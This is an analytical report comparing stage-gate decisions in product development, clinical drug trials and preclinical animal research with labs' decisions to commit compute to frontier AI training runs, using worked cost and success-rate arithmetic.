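# Stage-gate decisions in drug trials, chip tape-out and spaceflight, compared with decisions to start frontier AI training runs

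## What is a stage gate, and what does a frontier training run commit?

A stage gate is a planned decision point at which an organisation continues, changes, holds or stops a project before its next, costlier stage. Drug developers reach one before each phase of clinical trials, chip designers before they send a finished design to the factory, and space agencies before launch. In all of these fields, the next step costs far more than the last, and the organisation can recover little of what it uses up. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, or labs, face a similar decision when they start a frontier training run. Such a run is meant to produce a model at or near the best capability of its time, and it uses a large share of the lab's compute (the chip time it has available). Whether to release the finished model is a separate decision with its own tests.

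### The parts of a gate

The term "stage gate" comes from product development. The management scholar Robert Cooper developed the Stage-Gate method in the 1980s, according to *Stage-Gate*, a guide from the British innovation network KTN. Cooper's *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System* describes a series of stages, typically five, each with prescribed tasks. The gate before each stage is both a quality check and an investment decision.

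A gate needs evidence, criteria, someone to decide, and a list of possible verdicts. The evidence brings together what the project team learned in the stage just finished. Stage-Gate, the firm that markets the method, lists six standard criteria: strategic fit, competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, fit with the company's existing strengths, and financial reward against risk. A criterion can be a numerical threshold. In KTN's example, the team must forecast market growth, and the project passes if the forecast is at least 6% a year. The verdicts are go, kill, hold and recycle. Recycle means the team goes back to do more work.

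The handbook chapter *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System* assigns the gate decision to the senior managers who own the resources that the next stage needs. This matters because people who have spent a year on a project will usually want another year, whereas the managers who own the budget have other uses for the money. It also helps to write down a kill criterion, a result that will stop the project, before the actual result comes in, because a gate without one easily turns into a progress meeting.

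Stage-Gate compares the process to five-card stud poker, in which the bets grow as the players see more cards. The comparison holds only if early results help predict the final outcome. If they predict it poorly, a company can pass every gate and still place its largest bet knowing little about its chances of success.

### Why the power to stop can justify a start

Economists arrived at much the same structure through mathematics. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) models a project that pays for itself only if every stage is completed. Each stage adds to the cost and reveals a little more about the final benefit, and the funder can stop at any point.

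A companion paper by Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, has a two-stage version simple enough to check by hand. The paper was about whether the United States government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal, and the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the first stage costs 10, the second costs 90, and the expected benefit at the end is 80. Committing to both stages at the start would lose 20 on average. But suppose the first stage also reveals whether the expected benefit is 140 or 20, with equal odds. The funder can then pay the 90 only if the expected benefit is 140, for a gain of 50, and stop otherwise. Since that gain comes half the time, the average profit is 25 less the 10 spent on the first stage, or 15.

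So a project that isn't worth funding as a single commitment can be worth funding in two stages. If the stages cost K₁ and K₂, the expected benefit is R, and the first stage moves that expectation up or down by s, the first stage is worth funding when R + s is greater than 2K₁ + K₂. A more informative first stage has a larger s, so it can justify starting a project with a lower expected benefit.

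Roberts and Weitzman extended this to a project under continuous review. Let C be the expected cost still to come, μ the current estimate of the final benefit, and σ the standard deviation of that estimate, a measure of how uncertain it is. Under their assumptions the funder should continue if and only if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ], where Y is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The formula averages the part of a bell curve centred on zero that lies above μ, the expected benefit. The project should continue if that average is at least as large as the remaining cost. With a remaining cost of 100 and almost no uncertainty, the project needs an expected benefit of 100. With σ at 50, the threshold drops to about 79. With σ at 125, it drops to roughly zero, so the next step is worth funding even if the expected benefit is zero, because the funder will stop long before the end unless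 the news improves.

The formula assumes, for convenience, that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman defend this partly because so little is known about how uncertainty actually falls during research. If most of the uncertainty remains until the very end, gates in the middle are of little use. In the synfuels paper, Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four stopping points are, for practical purposes, as good as continuous review. They also noted that if the decision to fund is irrevocable, the project must pass the ordinary test that expected benefits exceed costs.

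### Money, time and closed options

"Irreversible" covers several kinds of loss. The simplest is money already spent, which should not affect the decision to continue because it is gone either way. In the Roberts and Weitzman rule, C is therefore only the remaining cost.

A company that halts a project halfway keeps the unspent half of the budget, but it cannot recover the months it worked on the project, and its competitors have had the same months to work on theirs.

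A commitment also closes options. Some close physically, since a launched spacecraft cannot return to the workshop for a new valve. Others close because a scarce resource is in use. A project that costs little money can still hold up several others if it occupies the only test stand, or the only large cluster of chips, that they need. This second kind of loss matters a good deal for AI labs, for reasons that depend on what a training run consists of.

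### How labs build a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. Labs do most of their exploring on small models, which are cheaper to train. A team tries a new mixture of data or a change to the model's design on a small model, and keeps what helps. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an essay from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes the principle as using the smallest model that gives a reliable signal.

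To judge whether a gain will hold at full size, the team trains a series of increasingly large models and fits a scaling law, a curve that predicts a model's loss or score from its size, data or compute. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The team then extends the curve to the intended size to get a forecast. How much to trust such forecasts depends on the evidence about how well small experiments predict full-size results.

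Pretraining comes next, and it is usually what people mean by "the run". The model learns to predict an enormous body of text, while engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state that they can resume or branch off from. The next stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. He adds that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

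That independence makes a gate harder to design. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article for three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining losses were nearly identical, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. The test set-ups varied, so the exact gaps deserve little weight, but a reviewer who looked only at loss at the end of pretraining would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

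Interconnects describes how experiments were spread across model sizes in Tülu 3, a project at the research institute Ai2. The team was retraining existing models, so this work came after pretraining. About 80% of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and finished in under a day on 8 or 32 chips. About 19% used a model with 70 billion parameters and took two or three days. Only a handful used 405 billion parameters, and each of those ran on 256 chips for several days. The team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints in all. Pretraining at a frontier lab is far larger, but it probably also involves many small experiments and few large ones. The essay also advises managers to expect some training runs to fail.

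### What a large run ties up

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is one of the few very large runs with a usable public estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry's computing, estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives a cost of about $130 million, and multiplying the high figures gives about $1.2 billion. The actual cost is probably well inside that range, since it would reach either end only if all three figures were at their lowest or all three at their highest.

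The final run is nevertheless a small part of the bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on the runs that produced released models with their whole research and development (R&D) spending on compute:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
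| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Some of the other 80 or 90% pays for testing before commitment. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who describes such experiments as the way to be sure of the algorithms before betting on the large run. But Denain and Wu's remainder also includes synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies trained and never released. A large run that went wrong would therefore be counted with the cheap experiments meant to prevent it. The shares also measure dollars rather than calculations, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

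Spending has since grown a lot. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Individual training runs have not necessarily grown at the same rate. Radar Digital reports that in December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and credited rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less", and notes that the total includes the later stages of training. A reply to that post points out that the largest models may have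 used more, because the statement covers only "most" of them.

Performing 10²⁶ operations costs between $120 million and $560 million if, as Denain and Wu assume, chips of Nvidia's H800 type cost $1.50 to $3 an hour and work at 15 to 35% of their peak speed during pretraining. The cost would be higher with reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently, and lower with newer chips. This range is between 1 and 6% of Anthropic's third-quarter spending, which also includes the cost of serving customers.

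So the cash cost of one run, though enormous, may no longer be the main thing at stake for the richest labs. Much of the money is committed before a lab decides which runs to spend it on. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes that figure from the company's filing for its stock-market listing. A lab that cancels a run under such arrangements gets no refund from its suppliers, but it can use the chip-hours for something else. If it goes ahead, it gives up whatever that other use would have produced.

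A frontier training run can take up many of the chips a company needs for other work. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer in 2025 that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have taken around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which "would be pretty irresponsible" when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. OpenAI has far more chips now, but these uses still compete for them. Pretraining teams also get only a few big runs a year, according to Interconnects, so an improvement that misses one has to wait for the next.

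A training run also commits time. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because a lab that started later, with better chips and algorithms, would overtake them. The estimate assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, with a plausible range of two to six, and faster progress would shorten the limit. At the threefold rate, a lab that loses four months to a bad run can get about 1.4 times as much from each operation when it restarts. This offsets part of the loss, but its rivals will have progressed too.

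A training run can go badly without crashing. GPT-4.5 finished training and went on sale, but observers widely found it disappointing, and You told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. A gate for training runs therefore has to define success against the alternatives before the run begins.

### The arithmetic of one gate

If a run costs 100 and an untested design succeeds with probability 0.4, each success costs 100 ÷ 0.4, or 250, on average.

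Now the lab adds a pre-test that costs 5 and passes 90% of the good candidates and 30% of the bad ones. Out of every 100 candidates, 36 of the 40 good ones and 18 of the 60 bad ones pass. The lab runs 54 candidates instead of 100, and two-thirds of the runs succeed. Expected spending per candidate is 5 for the test plus 54 for the run, or 59, and the cost per success falls to 59 ÷ 0.36, or about 164.

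The four good candidates that failed the test are false stops, meaning they were rejected but would have succeeded. How much they matter depends on what the lab is short of.

| | No test | With test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected spending per candidate | 100 | 59 |
| Cost per success | 250 | 164 |
| Successes from a budget of 1,000, with unlimited candidates | 4 | 6.1 |
| Successes from five candidates, with an unlimited budget | 2 | 1.8 |

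If money is short and ideas are plentiful, the test is clearly worth running. The lab loses one good candidate in ten, but the savings pay for trying others, and it ends up with 50% more successes. If the lab has only five candidates and no prospect of a sixth, it can't replace a good one that the test rejects. The test then saves 41 per candidate and loses 0.04 of a success on average, so it is worth running only if a success is worth less than 41 ÷ 0.04, or 1,025. When a run costs 100 and a success is worth 2,000, the lab should skip the test and run all five.

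A low success rate is a different kind of scarcity. If only one candidate in ten is good, the same test cuts the cost per success from 1,000 to about 456, a bigger saving than before. But each good candidate is also harder to replace, because finding another costs about 456 instead of 164.

Frontier labs probably face both situations at once. Denain and Wu describe them as having many plausible research directions, which favors strict testing. But a lab may have only one or two ideas that depart radically from the usual recipe, so this reason for strict testing may not apply to them.

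The recycle verdict is useful for those. Suppose the lab retests every candidate that fails, again at a cost of 5 and with the same pass rates. It then loses one good candidate in a hundred, and the cost per success rises from 164 to about 196. Each success recovered this way costs about 514, which is worthwhile if a success is worth 1,000 but not if it is worth 300. These figures hold only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. A design whose advantage appears only at large scale will fail a second small-scale test for the same reason it failed the first.

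## How do clinical trial phases decide which drugs go forward?

Drug developers test their candidates in stages, and thousands of past attempts provide good evidence of how many pass each one. A new drug normally goes through three phases of clinical trials, which are experiments on people, each larger than the one before. In the United States, the company developing the drug, known as the sponsor, decides whether to pay for the next trial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can forbid a trial and decides whether the drug may go on sale. The FDA seldom forbids a trial and approves about nine in ten applications to sell a drug, so when a drug's development ends early, the sponsor has nearly always made that decision.

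### Permission for first human use

Before testing a drug in people, the sponsor sends FDA an Investigational New Drug application, or IND. According to *Step 3*, FDA's guide to clinical research, the application contains animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, plans for the proposed trials and any results from earlier human use. The question at this stage is whether the drug is safe enough to give to people. It is much harder to learn from animals whether the drug will help patients.

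Under the federal rules in eCFR, a trial can begin 30 days after FDA receives the IND unless the agency orders a clinical hold, which bars the sponsor from giving the drug to trial subjects. The main grounds for holding a Phase I trial are an unreasonable risk to the subjects, unqualified investigators, misleading information about the drug, and too little data to assess the risks, but not doubts about whether the drug will work. In Phases II and III, FDA can also order a hold if the trial's plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives".

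Commenters disagreed about that difference when FDA was drafting the rules. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations, Part 3* records one comment arguing that the agency could not judge a Phase I trial's safety without also judging its science. Several others objected to FDA having this power over trials in any phase. The present rules fall between the two positions.

An ethics board, called an institutional review board, must approve each trial as well.

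### Phase I: safety and dose

A Phase I programme usually involves 20 to 80 people, according to eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, and lasts several months. Most participants are healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs are tested in cancer patients from the start. Researchers raise the dose step by step to learn how the body handles the drug, how much people can tolerate and what side effects appear. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen studied research costs at ten large drug companies and estimated in 2016 that this phase cost an average of about $25 million per drug, in 2013 dollars.

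The sponsor then decides whether to go on, and it does not need new permission from FDA. It can begin the next trial once it has sent the agency the plan and received the ethics board's approval, in either order. FDA may comment, but the eCFR describes such comments as "solely advisory" unless they come with a clinical hold.

A sponsor may stop developing a drug even after a good safety result. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a review of the field, gives the example of DSP-1181, a compound designed with AI, which its developers dropped after Phase I despite a favourable safety profile. Sponsors do this for many reasons, including competition from other drugs and changes in company strategy.

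### Phase II: first evidence of benefit

In Phase II, the sponsor gives the drug to patients who have the disease, usually no more than several hundred, over several months to two years. DiMasi and colleagues put the average cost of this phase at about $59 million. Its legal purpose is to evaluate whether the drug is effective, though the FDA warns that these trials "aren't large enough to show whether the drug will be beneficial". They do produce an estimate of the benefit, but it can be far off because there are so few patients.

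Rentosertib, a drug for a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how little evidence a sponsor may have at this point. Its early Phase II trial had 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* reports that the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 on placebo. The developer, Insilico Medicine, has since started Phase III.

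The move to Phase III is normally the largest commitment in the sequence. A sponsor can ask FDA for an end-of-Phase 2 meeting, which under the rules in eCFR should take place before the sponsor commits major resources to specific Phase III trials. The sponsor and FDA try to agree on the design and objectives of those trials, and FDA keeps minutes. Unless a significant scientific development intervenes, FDA presumes that trials run as agreed are adequate in design for seeking approval. The sponsor can therefore learn what sort of evidence will count before paying to collect it. The meeting is optional, and the sponsor still decides whether to proceed. FDA's strongest power at this stage is to propose ending the whole IND if there is convincing evidence that the drug does not work.

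### Phase III and regulatory review

Phase III trials test whether the benefit is real in a larger group of patients and whether it outweighs the harm. They typically last one to four years and have 300 to 3,000 participants, enough for researchers to also detect side effects too rare to have shown up earlier. A single pivotal trial, meaning one designed to support approval, costs between $30 million and $150 million, according to Prasad and Makary's *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026). DiMasi and colleagues put the average cost of the whole phase, which can include several trials, at about $255 million. A sponsor can avoid some of that cost by stopping a failing trial partway.

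If the results are good enough, the sponsor applies for permission to sell the drug, and this time FDA makes the decision. The review usually requires no new patients. The fee for an application with clinical data is more than $4 million, which is small compared with the cost of the trials.

The standard for that decision changed in February 2026. FDA had traditionally looked for two successful pivotal trials. Prasad and Makary, at the time two of the agency's most senior officials, announced that the new default would be one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as a well-understood mechanism or data from related drugs. They acknowledged that a useless drug has about a 250 in 10,000 chance of a falsely favourable result in one trial, but only a 6 in 10,000 chance in both of two trials. However, they argued that biology now provides much of the assurance that the extra trial used to provide.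 Former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

Requiring two successful trials also makes it more likely that an effective drug is rejected. A well-designed trial might have a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. The chance of succeeding twice is then 81%, so the old rule would reject almost one effective drug in five. The new default should reduce both these mistaken rejections and the cost, but it relies on the confirmatory evidence to identify ineffective drugs that a second trial would have exposed.

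### What the pass rates add up to

The most widely used figures cover 2011 to 2020 and come from a 2021 study by BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, with the data firms Informa and QLS. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) updated the series to 2014–2023 for Citeline, which now runs the underlying database. In both, a programme is one drug for one disease, so a drug being tested for three cancers counts as three programmes.

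| Step | Success rate, 2011–2020 | Success rate, 2014–2023 | Programmes entering this step per approval, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 47.3% | 12.7 |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 28.0% | 6.6 |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 55.0% | 1.9 |
| Regulatory review | 90.6% | 91.8% | 1.1 |
| Likelihood of approval from Phase I | 7.9% | 6.7% | |

The likelihood of approval is the product of the four rates. For 2011–2020 that is 0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906, or 0.079. One approval therefore took about 13 entrants (1 ÷ 0.079), and at the later rates it takes 15.

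FDA's guide has different numbers, with only 25 to 30% of drugs moving on from Phase III. That figure makes more sense as a share of the drugs that entered Phase I.

The last column of the table also shows how spending is divided among the phases. At DiMasi and colleagues' prices, each approval requires about $320 million of Phase I work, $390 million of Phase II and $490 million of Phase III. A Phase III programme costs ten times as much as a Phase I programme, but a company has to run so many more Phase I programmes that the totals are not far apart. The successful drug's own trials account for about $340 million of the $1.2 billion total, and trials of failed drugs account for the other 72%. That is close to the 75% of total development costs that *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes to failed candidates.

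The $1.2 billion estimate is much less certain. It combines costs and success rates from different samples, and it leaves out laboratory work and the cost of tying up capital for years. Some other estimates are lower even though they include more. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of $671 million for the three phases, including failures and the cost of capital. For the whole development of a new drug, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports estimates from $318 million to $2.8 billion.

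The likelihood of approval also varies widely between diseases. In Chancellor's update it is 19.1% for blood disorders and 4.5% for respiratory disease, so roughly 5 blood disorder drugs enter trials for each one approved, compared with 22 respiratory drugs. A company planning a respiratory drug would be far too optimistic if it relied on the industry average of 15.

### Why Phase II is the hardest gate

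Phase I mostly tests whether the body absorbs and tolerates the molecule. Chemists know a good deal about making such compounds, and researchers can lower the dose if the first one is too high. Phase II is the first proper test in patients of an idea about the disease, for example that blocking a certain protein will slow it down. If the idea is wrong, adjusting the dose will not help.

Sponsors also have a financial reason to be strict here, since the next step is the expensive one. They may abandon a drug that has some effect if it looks no better than its competitors. Chancellor names lack of market potential as a leading cause of discontinuation, especially in cancer, where many companies pursue similar drugs. The share of drugs with some real effect must therefore be higher than 28.9%, which is the share of programmes that sponsors took forward.

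About four in ten Phase III programmes fail, even though their drugs have passed the earlier phases. This is partly because Phase II often relies on a proxy that researchers can measure quickly, such as tumour shrinkage, while Phase III may need to show that patients live longer. But much of the failure comes from selecting drugs on the basis of small trials, in which some drugs look good only because the patients who received them happened to do well.

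Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 230 of every 1,000 drugs entering Phase II work. Phase II passes 80% of the drugs that work and 14% of those that don't. Phase III then passes 90% of the remaining drugs that work and 2.5% of the remaining drugs that don't.

| | Drugs that work | Drugs that don't work |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Phase II | 230 | 770 |
| Enter Phase III | 184 | 108 |
| Succeed in Phase III | 166 | 3 |

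About 29% of the drugs pass Phase II and 58% of those succeed in Phase III, the same as the industry's rates for 2011–2020. The example's inputs were chosen to match those rates, and other inputs could match them too. The example also leaves out drugs that companies drop for commercial reasons. Still, it shows that many drugs can fail in Phase III without anyone being incompetent. Phase II in this example removes 86% of the useless drugs, but so many enter it that they still make up 37% of the drugs that pass.

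The process also rejects 64 of the 230 drugs that work, 46 of them in Phase II. Published success rates don't show these false stops, because an effective drug that fails its trial looks just like an ineffective one.

A sponsor could improve its Phase III success rate by making Phase II stricter. If the stricter Phase II passed only 7% of the useless drugs and 70% of the good ones, Phase III success would rise from 58% to 68%, but the sponsor would end up with 13% fewer successful drugs. The Phase III success rate would rise whether that trade was good or bad, so it is a poor measure of how well the earlier gates work.

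### The rates since 2020

Success rates have been falling for at least a decade. Chancellor lists successive estimates of the likelihood of approval as 10.4%, 9.6%, 7.9% and 6.7%. The Phase I success rate fell most, from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this to sponsors now enrolling more patients in Phase I and looking for early signs of benefit, so they can drop weak drugs sooner.

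That may be right, but if Phase I were only removing drugs that used to fail later, success rates in Phases II and III should have risen, whereas both fell. Chancellor suggests that companies have already developed the easier drugs and now work on harder diseases, and that they may also be more willing to take risks. The white paper advertises Citeline's own tool for estimating success rates. More generally, *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) warned that industry-curated databases may suffer from selection bias.

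More recent evidence suggests that the decline has paused. According to IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*, better Phase III results made drug development more productive in 2024. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide success rates held steady in 2025.

Citeline reports a more encouraging figure, but it measures whether trials met their main goal, and a sponsor can still drop a drug after a successful trial. *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (Muscara and Noll, 2026) counted 4,364 industry trials that finished in 2025 and 1,002 that ended early. Among diseases with at least 25 positive trials, the average share of completed trials that met their main goal rose from 31% in 2024 to 42% in 2025. This selection favours diseases with many successes. Trials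 with no published result also count against the rate, so some of the rise could come from quicker reporting.

The median duration of clinical development rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by the head of clinical development at IQVIA. Finding and enrolling patients took longer, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between trials had grown by three months. The Applied Clinical Trials article attributes those gaps partly to sponsors deciding late which drugs to continue, so a gate can add considerable time to a project even when the drug goes forward.

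### Do drugs developed with AI pass more often?

Roland also reports that small companies' drug programmes using AI had a 75% success rate in Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar companies' programmes without AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well. Too few of the AI programmes had finished Phase III to analyse.

IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) advertises the company's services for planning and running trials, and IQVIA gains when drug companies are optimistic enough to start more of them. But Roland acknowledges that the group of programmes is small, because IQVIA included only those whose use of AI it could verify, and that there was no improvement across the industry as a whole.

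An earlier analysis found the same pattern. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 AI-generated molecules that had completed Phase I by the end of 2023 succeeded, while the Phase II success rate was around 40%, in line with historical averages. With only 24 molecules, the true Phase I success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, however, concludes that such compounds progress through trials at much the same rate as conventional ones.

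The Phase I advantage, if it is real, has two plausible explanations. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that AI has become good at designing well-behaved molecules but not yet at predicting whether acting on a given target will help patients. The other explanation, which *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes to Bender and colleagues, is that AI companies have mostly chosen well-studied biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Roland's comparison can't rule this out because it matches companies by type and size but not by how novel their drugs are.

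Either way, the gain is worth less than it looks, because the developer saves only Phase I programmes, which are the cheapest. Putting a 75% Phase I success rate into the 2014–2023 figures raises the likelihood of approval from 6.7% to 10.6%. The number of entrants per approval falls from 15 to about 9, which saves about six Phase I programmes, but each approval still takes seven Phase II programmes and two Phase III programmes.

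## Why do drugs that work in animals so often fail in people?

Before a drug's first human trial, most of the evidence that it might help patients comes from animals. An animal study is a proxy, a cheaper test whose result stands in for the outcome that matters. Few treatments tested in animals become approved medicines. Some fail because the animal result was misleading, others because the sponsor ran out of money, chose the wrong dose or lost interest. Published failure rates combine these cases, so it matters how researchers calculated them.

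### How many treatments get from animals to approval

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) made the broadest count, in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*. They collected 367 treatments for 54 human diseases, not all of them drugs, from 122 systematic reviews (structured surveys of the research on a question). For each treatment, they looked for a first human study, a first randomised trial (in which chance decides who gets the treatment) and regulatory approval.

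The main results cover the 281 treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old, because newer treatments have had less time to succeed. Half of the 281 reached a human study, 40% reached a randomised trial and 5% won approval. Across all 367 treatments, the figures were 45%, 36% and 4%.

Of the 281 treatments, 166 were for diseases of the circulation, including stroke, and only 1% of these won approval, compared with about 10% of the rest. The sample came from reviews written to study the step from animals to people, and Ineichen and colleagues warn that researchers may write such reviews more often in fields that have already had some success. For 31% of the treatments that reached people, the earliest animal study on record came after the earliest human one, so it can't have informed the decision to start testing in people.

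Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, chose a narrower field and a stricter definition of success. They collected 1,257 studies, published between 1990 and 2010, of treatments for sudden injuries such as burns and spinal cord damage in rats, mice and other small animals. About 20% of the studies showed evidence of progress to human trials. Those studies yielded 83 drugs with enough clinical information to classify:

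| Outcome | Number of drugs |
|---|---|
| New drug approved for the tested use | 3 |
| Approved for the tested use, with reservations (for example, not the first drug of its type) | 4 |
| Approved for a different use | 29 |
| Approved only in certain countries | 5 |
| Failed in Phase II or Phase III | 15 |
| Not approved: still experimental, or no route to approval | 27 |

Three out of 83 is 3.6%, and with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10%. All 83 drugs had already reached human trials, so the rate for everything that researchers tried in animals must be lower. But the 83 include established medicines such as statins, which could never have counted as new drugs. Leaving out all 29 drugs with approval for another use gives 3 out of 54, or 5.6%. Among the drugs that got a clear answer for the tested use, 7 won approval and 15 failed, which is a much better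 record than 3.6% suggests. Many of the others never had a decisive trial.

Approved drugs could still have safety problems. Growth hormone, one of the three successes, had worked in animals with burns, but in a trial of 532 critically ill adults, 44% of those who received it died, compared with 18% of those who did not. Entwistle and colleagues found major safety concerns with six of the seven drugs approved for the tested use, though they added this analysis after the study had begun and counted large lawsuits among their criteria for a major concern.

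### Why high agreement and low approval can both be true

Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% concordance between positive results in animals and in people, which seems to conflict with a 5% approval rate. The 86% compares how often animal and clinical studies came out positive, and is not the share of treatments that worked in animals and also worked in people. Among the 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each, 79% of the animal studies and 62% of the clinical studies were positive. The researchers calculated a ratio between the two rates for each treatment, then combined the ratios to get 0.86.

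An average of this kind can suggest perfect agreement even when animal and human results rank drugs in opposite orders. Suppose one drug succeeds in 80% of its animal studies and 40% of its human studies, while another succeeds in 40% and 80%. The human-to-animal ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average to 1 on the logarithmic scale that statisticians normally use for ratios. But anyone choosing between the two drugs by their animal results would pick the one that does worse in people.

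The results for individual diseases show that the ratio has little to do with approval. It was 0.88 for circulatory diseases, where 1% of treatments were approved, and 0.66 for cancer, where 20% were. The cancer ratio is based on only three treatments, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

The type of human study matters too. Early clinical studies are often small and have no comparison group, which makes a positive result easier to get. In randomised trials, the share of positive results fell to 50%. Ineichen and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap between early promise and approval. Strict trials and regulators may be discarding good treatments, or the animal and early human studies may share weaknesses that make their results agree whether or not they are right. The team leans towards the second explanation, partly because treatments they had counted as promising,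 such as melatonin for stroke, have still not become standard care.

Rough arithmetic reconciles the numbers. If 40% of treatments reach a randomised trial and half of those get a positive result, 20% remain. The total falls to 5% if three-quarters of those are never approved, which is not surprising, since a sponsor may need further, larger trials and a reason to pay for them.

*Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 121 publications on how well animal results agree with human results and found reported success rates from 0 to 100%. Some of that range comes from differences in what the studies measured. For example, in one old set of results from rats and dogs, 74% of all predictions were correct, but only 68% of the positive ones were.

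### What the reasons for failure show

Another approach is to ask why drugs fail in human trials. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 32 publications covering six decades. (NAMs, or new approach methodologies, could replace animal tests with methods such as lab-grown human tissue and computer models.) The average failure rate from Phase I onwards was about 90% in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. Biological causes, meaning too little benefit, too much harm or problems with how the body handles the drug, accounted for 77% of failures. The other failures had commercial, strategic or undisclosed causes.

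The 77% is an average of 36 overlapping datasets, some with fewer than ten drugs. Several of the researchers work for groups that oppose animal testing, such as Doctors Against Animal Experiments, or for makers of alternatives, such as Emulate, which sells chips lined with human cells. They disclosed these ties and registered their methods in advance. Their interests are a bigger concern for the paper's interpretation of the 77% as evidence that animal testing predicts poorly than for the figure itself.

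That does not follow, because a drug can also fail to help patients if the company gave too low a dose, enrolled the wrong patients or chose a protein that has little to do with the disease. Even with an excellent animal test, most failures would be biological if nearly all the candidates were bad and companies seldom dropped drugs for other reasons. Groenen objected that the paper had confused where drugs fail with why they fail. In their reply, *Six decades of evidence*, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) wrote that the 77% summarises reported reasons for failure and that they had not measured how well any animal test predicts human results. They still consider differences between species a plausible and potentially important contributor.

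### How an animal result can mislead

According to Leenaars and colleagues, one camp holds that species differ too much for animals to predict human responses, while the other holds that animals can predict them well enough and blames badly run experiments. *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity in preclinical animal research?* (Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga, 2018) distinguishes external validity, which is whether a result applies beyond the experiment, from internal validity, which is whether the experiment was sound. The two problems need different remedies, because running an experiment better doesn't make the wrong animal a better predictor of human responses.

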